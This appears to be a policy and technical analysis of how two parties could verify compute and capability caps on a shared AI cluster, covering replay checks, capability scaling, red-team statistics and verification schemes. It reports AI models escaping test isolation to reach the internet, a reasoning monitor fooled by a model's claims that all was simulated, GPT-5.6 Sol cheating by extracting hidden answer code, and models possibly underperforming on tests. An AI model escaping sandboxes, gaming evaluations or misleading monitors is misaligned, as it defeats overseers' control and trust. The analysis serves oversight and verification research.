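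Random sampling would probably not have found the problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a verifier who read 3,200 runs at random would have had only a 13 per cent chance of picking any of the six. Testing the limit directly would have taken much less work. Engineers could have tried to reach an outside address from each practice network before the exercise began, which would have revealed the open connection immediately. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

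Such a test would not have protected OpenAI, because its models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. An ordinary attempt to connect to the internet would have failed, and the isolation would have looked sound. A verifier therefore has to test for open routes before the run and monitor traffic during it. A recorder like the Secure Gateway Device could monitor the traffic if it covered every link.

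Anthropic's first review was also incomplete. Its follow-up assessment from September explains that the company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and that the agent had missed a set of them, including a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasises that a single outside partner had built all four environments, so one faulty setup affected many tests that looked independent.

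The follow-up also changed the explanation. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing strong evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents. The monitor missed the incident with the malicious package because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. This is a reason for A not to rely on an AI auditor that reads B's own account of what B was doing. A record of the network traffic would have shown the connection regardless of the model's reasoning.

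A commentary in SC Media from October 2026 proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, the network rules actually in effect, the permitted targets, and the model and its safeguards. Customers could then check whether a fault discovered months later had affected their tests. Such a record would also help on the shared cluster, where A and B may learn only after the month ends that a meter, a filter or a network rule was set up wrongly.

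### Estimating what went undetected

Anthropic's incidents are publicly known because it kept the transcripts and chose to search them and publish the results. A limited party that was deliberately breaking a limit would do none of this. Publicly known cases therefore overrepresent accidents, clumsy violations and organisations that report their own mistakes, and they cannot be used to calculate how often limits fail. Repeating the same search does not help much, because it may miss whatever the first one missed.

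A and B could measure part of the gap by planting violations. An outsider they both trust could run small undeclared jobs on the cluster, or send forbidden requests from B's account with B's permission, without telling the people who operate the checks. If the checks caught 15 of 20 planted violations, A could estimate that they miss about a quarter of real violations of the same kind. Because 20 is a small sample, the true figure could easily be anywhere from a tenth to a half. The checks would also miss a larger share of violations by someone more inventive than the outsider.

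## Measurements of how far a compute limit bounds capability

Suppose every check on the shared cluster works, and A knows that B performed at most 2.6 × 10^23 operations there this month. A probably cares less about that number than about what B can do with those operations, such as break into A's networks. To get from a limit on operations to a limit on abilities, A has to make three assumptions, none of which holds in general: that a given number of operations produces a fixed level of ability, that tests can find this level, and that B has no other way to reach its goal.

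Even the conclusion is hard to state, because "B can do at most Y" requires a scale on which to place Y. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps as a thermometer does, so nobody can say whether a ten-point gain on a benchmark is large or small. A and B can avoid part of this problem by naming a task, as in "B cannot break into a network of this kind", which doesn't require a scale.

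### Caps on training

Compute is a fairly good guide to ability when the training method stays the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better methods change what a given amount of compute buys. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 published and internal test scores and this formula:

score = σ(slope × (C − D))

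C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. On this scale GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The next step was to relate ability to training compute:

C = k × ln F + b

F is the number of training operations, k measures how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models and found an average of 0.168. Meta trained the models in each family the same way at several sizes, so the differences within a family come mainly from compute. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

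At that rate, B could use its 2.6 × 10^23 operations to match training that took 1.6 × 10^24 at the start after one year, and 9.4 × 10^24 after two. To hold B's training ability steady, A would have to cut the allowance to 4.3 × 10^22 operations after one year and 7.2 × 10^21 after two.

The factor of 6 is very uncertain, mostly because the three Llama families give different values of k.

| Basis for k | Yearly gain (95% range) | B's allowance is worth, after one year | After two years |
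|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5× (2 to 10) | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| LLaMA 2 | 4× (1 to 10) | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20× (7 to 50) | 5.2 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Average of the three | about 6× | 1.6 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, but lacked the data to test this. If methods improve faster for large runs, a party with a small allowance benefits less than the table suggests.

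The rate can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which uses the same method as Ho and colleagues, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. An agreement that shrinks B's allowance by a fixed factor each year could therefore be far too strict or far too loose by its second year.

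A training cap still delays B. By the second formula, cutting B from the whole cluster to a tenth of it lowers the ability of the best model B could train by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 points. That is slightly less than the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3, two OpenAI models from early 2025. Better methods would make up the difference in about sixteen months.

The delay shrinks if B can save a partly trained model at the end of the month and continue training it with the next month's allowance. Twelve monthly allowances add up to 3.1 × 10^24 operations. The agreement would have to limit the total compute used for any one model, as well as the compute used in any one month.

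Recent disclosures suggest that absolute thresholds have also become less useful over time. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he concluded a legal threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

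On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to train dangerous models. A commenter replied that "most" does not rule out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. The reply is right about the wording, but a higher compute requirement would only delay the problem. At 2.6 × 10^23 operations a month, B would need 32 years to accumulate 10^26 operations and just over three years to accumulate 10^25, even if training methods never improved.

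### Loss as a yardstick

Parties who distrust operation counts could instead limit a measured property of the model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss. Pretraining, the main phase of a language model's training, teaches it to predict the next token in a text. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, and 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

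The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's own loss figures on internal code that the models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

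A cap on loss doesn't loosen every year as a cap on compute does, because a pretraining method that gets more out of the same compute also lowers the loss.

But loss does not reflect the second phase of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this objection on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities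 but not an upper bound".

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he also argues that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. B would have an incentive to do this under a cap. A zero-knowledge proof that B's model attains a certain loss would not prevent this, because the model really would have the inflated loss.

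Comparing developers is the easier problem. Loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so two companies' figures normally can't be compared. But Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, divided into tokens the same way, and got 0.819. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Microsoft's AI chief as saying that this makes the figures directly comparable. A and B could agree on a secret test text in the same way, which would give them a decent measure of pretraining, about half of what they want to know.

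Kaplan would add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The finished model's score includes the effects of reinforcement learning, but it still depends on how well the testers bring out what the model can do.

### Caps on running a model

If B may only run the named model, better training methods no longer matter. The allowance comes to about 1.3 trillion tokens, and the remaining uncertainty is how much B can accomplish with them.

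B can spend its token allowance on 1.3 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, or on 1.3 million answers in which the model reasons for a million tokens. Dividing work among several copies of a model also improves results. R&D World reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on a benchmark as a single model and 91.9 in a mode that hands parts of the work to other copies, so the same model missed over a quarter fewer points. A token cap restricts this because the extra copies use extra tokens, but B can concentrate its tokens on the few tasks that matter most to it.

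Repeated attempts matter more when B can tell that an attempt worked. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *How good is Mythos?* explains that the model counted as the first to complete the test because it finished all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts. The formula for checking random records also applies here. If one attempt in ten succeeds on average, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and 44 attempts give 99 per cent.

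If one such attempt takes 100 million tokens, B's monthly allowance covers 13,000 attempts. Even if only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, B would have a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. An attacker on a real network would risk discovery with every attempt, but someone searching for a flaw in a copy of a program could keep failing unnoticed until the tokens ran out.

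Fine-tuning takes very little compute by comparison. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of specialised material takes 6 × 10^20 operations, or 0.2 per cent of B's allowance. A cap on operations therefore does almost nothing to stop B from adapting the model to a particular purpose. To prevent that, A needs a separate ban on changing the weights, which the model's fingerprint would help to check.

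In distillation, a small model is trained on a larger one's answers. If the named model wrote 10 billion tokens of answers, and B trained a 10-billion-parameter model on them, both steps together would take about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, or 1 per cent of the allowance. The small model then needs only a tenth as many operations per token, so the rest of the allowance would cover nearly 13 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion. The small model's output would be worse in general, but perhaps not on the one task B had trained it to do. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the final training run doesn't show how much compute went into the teacher. An inspector who looked only at the small model's training run would undercount the compute used for the same reason.

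### What a failed test can show

A could test the named model itself by having experts try hard to make it break into a practice network. Success would prove that the model can do the task. Failure would be weaker evidence that B will fail too, because the experts may have used poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few tokens. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and its effect can be large. An older forecast by Apollo Research predicted that in early 2026 simple agents would solve 54 per cent of the tasks on a programming benchmark and the best agents 87 per cent.

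Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a failure to find harm provides. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The simplest case is a fixed list of independent tests. If a model produces no harmful output in 520 tests, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. Kaur criticises people who dismiss such tests altogether. A clean result is strong evidence that harm is not fairly common, because otherwise the model would almost certainly have failed at least once. But a model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would pass all 520 tests 59 per cent of the time.

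An upper limit of one success in 174 attempts is of little use to A if B can make 13,000 attempts, because it allows for about 75 successes. If A spent its whole nine-tenths of the cluster on testing for a month, and all 117,000 attempts of the same length failed, the 95 per cent upper limit on B's chance of succeeding at least once in 13,000 attempts would still be 28 per cent. Bringing this limit below 5 per cent would take about 58 times as many attempts as B can make, all of them failures, and would occupy the entire cluster for almost six months.

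Kaur shows that the value of a failed testing campaign as evidence depends on how often the procedure succeeds with a dangerous model and how often it succeeds with an acceptable one. Suppose A thinks the model is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable. If the two rates are 90 and 10 per cent, one failed campaign lowers the odds of danger to 1 to 9. If they are 90 and 85 per cent, it lowers the odds only to 2 to 3, even though the procedure is just as good at breaking dangerous models.

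Here the whole campaign counts as one trial, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, hasn't run a hundred independent tests. To measure the first rate, the testers need a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. If the model under test recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly, the measured rate will be too high and the failure will be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

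A June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates how far a careful test can be from setting an upper limit on capability. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting the hidden source code that gave a task's expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts.

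| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The judgement is reasonable, and METR had tested many earlier models, but it is not a measured upper limit. An argument from the trend would miss a sudden improvement.

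METR had already used this kind of reasoning explicitly in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it tried to bound what OpenAI might achieve over the next six months from its experience with earlier systems and the trend in time horizons. Tests help set such a bound only if they include tasks the model cannot do, and these are becoming scarce. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that researchers could for a time point to low scores on hard new benchmarks, but that in early 2026 models began to reach the top of METR's set of tasks as well.

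### B's own models, chips and staff

Even a perfect limit on B's use of the shared system would not limit B's computing elsewhere, just as the safeguards on the Cray did not cover India's own supercomputers. If B owned another 1,000 chips of the same kind in a different building, its allotment on the shared cluster would be about 9 per cent of its total capacity.

A can hope to limit only the difference the shared system makes, which researchers call uplift. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how to measure uplift for biological weapons. Novices carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with access to a model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. If B's staff would complete a task in 20 of 100 trials by themselves and in 35 with the shared system, a tighter cap could remove at most the 15 extra successes.

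Uplift also depends on what B already has. A team with good laboratories that lacks one piece of knowledge may gain a great deal from a short answer, while a team that has its own equally good model may gain nothing. A can learn little about either case from a trial with novices. A would need to know B's outside resources to predict the effect of the cap, and the agreement probably gives A no right to inspect them.

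The shared system can also add to these resources. B can export the named model's answers and use them to train a model on its own chips. An egress limit slows this down, but text takes up little space, and no accounting on the shared cluster would detect the training.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Followers can distil the leaders' models, copy proven efficiency gains, and train on similar material for less money. By this estimate, such borrowing closes about half of the gap for companies that are short of chips. The figure is rough because nobody can observe Chinese progress without the borrowing, but it suggests that a party with a small compute allowance and good access to others' work may not stay far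 behind.

### Narrower claims

Some arguments for a ceiling on ability come from mathematics instead of tests. If every possible method for solving a problem takes more operations than B is allowed, B can't solve it, however clever its model is. Most such arguments rest on unproved assumptions, which can turn out to be false. One such assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on it. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation found by AI, with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic published another.

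After the refutation, A can no longer say that B could never find a much better method for a problem of this kind. But the refutation doesn't reduce the number of operations needed to run the named model or today's other models, and a method that is faster on enormous problems can be slower on those of practical size.

Claims about a fixed setup are safer. If the checks on the cluster hold, A can say that B received at most 1.3 trillion tokens from the named model there, without having to estimate how much capability those tokens gave B. If the agreement also forbids training and A can check that the weights never changed, A can rule out fine-tuning and distillation on the shared chips.

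If the agreement fixes the model, its tools, the instructions it receives and the number of tokens per attempt, A can estimate B's chance of success by testing under the same conditions. Suppose the agreement allowed B ten attempts at a certain kind of task each month, and the model failed all 520 of A's tests on that kind of task. A could then be 95 per cent confident that B's chance of succeeding even once in a month was below about 6 per cent. A would learn almost nothing from the same tests if B could write its own instructions, because B may be better at elicitation than A's testers. A would also have to repeat the tests whenever B got a new tool or a larger token budget.

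## Expert assessments of complete verification schemes

Verifying even a narrow claim about the shared cluster requires several checks. A proof can identify the model and a meter can show that the chips were busy, but neither would reveal a second cluster elsewhere. Several groups have therefore combined such checks into complete schemes and assessed whether these would convince a rival.

### Five schemes

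Baker and colleagues' scheme has six layers, each of which should meet all four subgoals by itself. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, either network taps or sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. To assess the scheme, Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, looked for ways to cheat each mechanism, and asked 18 experts to point out errors or answer technical questions. They could outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

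Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small data centres and that treaties may have to cover secret military work. One of their schemes needs simple verification devices in each data centre, plus a jointly inspected data centre that runs confidential checks. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. By their ratings, A and B could verify joint ownership now, but not yet a cap on B's computing.

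*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts more weight on physical access. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas most of the technical methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart based their rough estimates on earlier papers and discussions with experts.

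Naci Cankaya, also of MIRI, designed a system for states that don't trust each other's electronics. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, recorders similar to the Secure Gateway Device hash the traffic of each group of servers. The verifier picks hashes, and the prover feeds the traffic they were computed from into a sealed environment with at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster reruns the work, and the environment releases a verdict only if they all agree. Each side can use fast accelerators that it doesn't trust, because the accelerators never receive the declared answer and so can't fake a match.

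Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) addresses the different problem of checking that AI companies are spending less of their computing on making AI more capable. A company would log every job's chip-hours and details such as the user, chip type and data. It would sort the jobs by purpose, estimate idle time and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

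Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under strong pressure to cheat. On the shared cluster, an error of 6 per cent of total capacity would be 1.6 × 10^23 operations, or 60 per cent of B's allotment.

| Scheme | Main components | What the parties have to trust | Time or cost | Gap the authors admit |
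|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Chip features, network taps, sensors, evidence from people | Chip makers, jointly vetted devices or staff who talk, depending on the layer | People-based layers soonest; replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion | Small-scale use; technical layers that a state could evade |
| Harack and colleagues | Simple devices in data centres; a jointly inspected data centre | Hardware and code that both sides have inspected | A few years of serious effort | Mobile devices, especially weapons |
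| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections, chip tracking, partial replay, limits on links | Inspectors, cameras and a shared site for replay | Inspections at once; most other methods take years | Disguised workloads; training spread over many sites |
| Cankaya | Traffic recorders, three audit clusters, guards | Each side's own simple devices; optical parts that both can inspect | Targets: weeks or months, and under 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware | Hidden data centres |
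| Dean and Larsen | Job logs, public totals, an auditor | The auditor and the completeness of the logs | Basic version needs a database and audits | Computing bought elsewhere, mislabelled research, deceitful executives |

None of these verdicts comes from a test of a whole scheme, and they are not fully independent. Miles Brundage co-wrote the reports by Baker and by Harack, Scher worked on both Harack's report and his own with Thiergart, and Cankaya thanks Scher and Baker for feedback. Their shared optimism is therefore weaker evidence than the same verdict from groups that had never worked together.

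### Evidence from people

Meters, recorders and replay can't detect a hidden cluster, but somebody has to build it, supply it and keep it running.

In the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues describe, staff can confidentially read some of what their employer has declared. For example, an engineer who had installed 500 chips in another building would notice if the declaration omitted them. The verifier would regularly meet staff in person to make it harder for the employer to silence them, and might offer them anonymity or a reward.

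Interviews can also expose a violation that nobody meant to reveal, because people who agree to lie may contradict one another. The parties would decide beforehand which questions are permitted, to protect other secrets. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other side's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But this evidence is hard for outsiders to check. If A and B are companies, they have no intelligence agencies and would have to depend on a friendly government.

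How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. If each person who knew about a violation independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 10 per cent with five people, 64 per cent with 50 and over 99 per cent with 287. A state would pick loyal people and watch them, so the real chances could be much lower.

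Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The more cautious view seems right for the shared cluster, because two or three technicians might be enough to run a forbidden job on B's hundred chips, and Baker and colleagues doubt that personnel layers would catch small-scale violations. A hidden site with thousands of chips would involve far more people. A state could build it under water to avoid satellites, for example, but few companies know how to do that, and the staff of any company it hired would know about the site.

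People who could report tampering also help protect the technical checks. A former chip-industry employee told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, so planting a flaw would create witnesses. Automation could weaken this protection by reducing the number of engineers, although data centres would probably still need people to build and maintain them.

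### How soon a scheme could work

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the US government could make American companies slow down with essentially no further preparation. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check how it divided its compute. If penalties were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might suffice.

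That estimate is shorter than the five years of effort that Harack and colleagues have in mind because the two are for different situations. A government can order a company on its own territory to open its records. A rival state won't let foreign auditors read everything, so the verifier needs technology that can check the records without revealing them. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that greater access can often replace missing technology. If A and B were two companies answerable to the same court, they could start with auditors this month, while two rival governments would have to wait for the equipment.

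Cankaya's timetable of weeks or months is a design goal, and the case for meeting it is incomplete. Most components are already available commercially, but nobody has built the hardwired device that would remove hidden messages from network traffic. Cankaya also doesn't know exactly what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, which affects the cost. Harack's longer timetable is more plausible for a system that has to withstand a state's attempts to defeat it.

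Hidden sites are a larger omission. In a discussion of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that the design needs, at a minimum, a way of tracking chips that both sides trust. The reply was that the objection was right and the problem very important, but that it was out of scope because the solutions seemed more political than technical. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips, whereas many small data centres could share one training run. Older chips are harder to trace because nobody recorded their movements from the start.

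Expert assessments also depend on how much error the parties can tolerate. Baker and colleagues think external sensors suit the early years of an agreement, when a small share of unexplained computing is still harmless. That share becomes more dangerous every year as compute needs fall. Cankaya expects totals of training operations to be too coarse to reveal covert development and wants evidence that identifies every run of a model.

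One reason for optimism is that a cheat must avoid detection every time to remain in the agreement. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If B would gain $1 million from a violation and lose $20 million if A found out, a detection chance just over 5 per cent would deter it. This reasoning fails if B would gain a decisive advantage or thinks A would not dare to impose the penalty.

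It also fails if B can blame every mismatch on faulty equipment. A hash that doesn't match looks the same whether B cheated, a chip made an error or the checking software had a bug. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure normal error rates in advance and agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends in a finding of malfunction or cheating.

### Three inspections or seven

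In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on military strategy, recounts that seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could settle doubtful cases, but each visit also gave them a chance to spy.

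Neither number came from a seismologist. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. If there were 70 doubtful tremors in a year and one was a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would have a 4 per cent chance of visiting it under the Soviet offer and a 10 per cent chance under the American one. The governments also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks.

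A and B could have the same argument about replay. Rerunning 3,200 records instead of 300 is much more likely to find a rare false record, but if A's staff rerun them, they also see over ten times as many of B's prompts.

The War on the Rocks article argues that AI makes this conflict worse. Better analysis helps a verifier detect violations, but it also helps the verifier infer secrets from harmless-looking reports. Regular statements about chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store them until it had better AI to analyze them. Domestic opponents of an agreement could point to any remaining doubt and demand still more access. Adding a layer of verification may therefore make an agreement harder to accept, an effect that counting the layers does not capture.

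The proposed remedy is to design each check so that it separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the inspected party verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The article calls this "filterability" and treats it as unproven against a state.

Researchers in nuclear arms control have built equipment on this principle. CIVET, a system that Cankaya cites, analyses radiation readings from a warhead. The readings could reveal how the warhead works, so inspectors see only whether the object passed. Both sides developed the software that processes the readings, and it runs on simple hardware that both can inspect. Another system, TRIS, does a similar job with a compressed radiation measurement and custom hardware.

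These systems show that a check can release an agreed result while keeping the underlying measurement secret. They are weaker evidence that this would work for AI. Cankaya writes that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Rerunning a language model takes much more complicated chips, so his design uses separate clusters for each side.

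Some checks risk revealing more of B's secrets than others. A learns very little about B from one "pass" a month. But A could learn from a continuous power reading when B is busy and perhaps what kind of work it is doing, so an outsider should hold the readings and give A only a verdict.

### Who would accept the checks

Chips are an awkward basis for an agreement with China because the United States already restricts their export. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that such controls make monitoring compute contentious. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A government that suspects back doors is unlikely to accept a signed report from an American chip, or a licence that an American company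 can refuse to renew. It might accept a recorder outside the chip if its own engineers could inspect the recorder and see everything it sends.

The leading state may also object because, as the War on the Rocks article points out, a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead has little reason to warn rivals of its progress. The article's own proposal is less restrictive than a cap on capability. The two governments could continue development, but would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them.

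Support inside the industry grew after the security incidents of July 2026. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that over a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement that month. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. However, it is easier for a company to support developing these tools than to accept foreign inspectors in its own data centres.

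Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI development would outweigh the harm from badly designed regulation. They still recommend developing verification technology faster, so that parties who distrust each other have the option of an agreement. Early funding was small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

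### A demonstration for A and B

A and B could use these parts to build a demonstration for their own cluster. They would first choose a third party to run the checks. Baker and colleagues expect provers to trust a third party's good faith more readily than a rival's, though it may take longer to set up and be less effective.

The agreement should give B 100 specific chips for the month instead of a tenth of the cluster's measured operations. It should count the cap in chip-hours, since the number of operations those chips perform depends on the number format. A then doesn't have to estimate B's total from a power meter, which could leave more than B's whole allotment unaccounted for. A needs evidence that B cannot use the other 900 chips, and that B's 100 chips run only the named model and do no training.

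| Item | A receives | B receives | The outsider holds | Failure it would catch | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count, seals and cameras | A signed count and any alarms | The same count; an escort for every inspector | Camera recordings | Extra chips, missing chips, opened servers | Other buildings |
| A's attested sessions on 900 chips | A signed report from each chip | No access to A's work | A log of interruptions | B restarting A's chips for its own use | Tampering that leaves the session running |
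| Proofs of which model replied | Secrecy for its weights | Proofs for replies that B selects | The agreed model's fingerprint | A cheaper substitute model | Replies that B doesn't select |
| Recorder on the network links | Hashes of B's traffic | A copy of everything the recorder sends | A second copy of the hashes | Deleted or altered records | Work whose results never cross the link |
| Replay of 3,200 random records | Pass or fail | A list of failures and time to explain them | The weights and opened records, during the test only | Another model behind declared replies | Very rare violations; undeclared work |
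| Power sensors on B's chips | A monthly verdict on training | A copy of the readings | The full readings | Training disguised as ordinary use | Short bursts and new disguises |
| Staff reports and interviews | Confirmed findings | A chance to respond | Informants' names | Collusion and hidden sites | A small, loyal team |

If B used a forbidden model for 1 per cent of its declared requests, replay would almost certainly catch it. Physical tampering with A's chips is harder to catch. Suppose inspectors closely examine 30 of the 900 chips at random each month. If B has altered 100 of them, enough to double its share, the inspectors have a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one in the first month. If B has altered only ten, the chance is 29 per cent, but those ten chips would add only a tenth to B's allotment. If B left them in place for a year, the chance of discovery would rise to about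 98 per cent. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip.

A should not multiply the miss rates of the different checks as if they were independent. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of violations would together miss 1 per cent if their failures were unrelated, but most of the checks here rely on the same seals, cameras and guards. If B bribed a guard, it could bypass the recorder, disconnect a sensor and carry out a disk on the same night. Using guards from different employers would help, as would having someone from outside the site interview them.

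In a dispute, the outsider could first rerun a failed record on matching chips, then examine B's explanation in private, and finally send an inspector. Each step would have a deadline. The agreement could treat B's refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, so that B would gain nothing by stalling.

The cost may be the hardest part to justify for such a small cluster. Cankaya's target of 1 to 10 per cent corresponds to the price of ten to a hundred chips, and a hundred chips is B's whole share. The audit room might take up three racks, while all 1,000 accelerators could fit in 14 of the newest racks. It would make more sense for many clusters to share one audit room, but B's records would then have to leave the building, which Cankaya's design is meant to avoid. Two companies that trust the same auditor could leave out the three separate audit clusters and let the auditor rerun the records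 on a single machine.

The demonstration covers one building. If A also wants to know whether B has a second cluster, it will need B's chip purchase records, suppliers who can confirm them, and permission to interview the people who install the machines.
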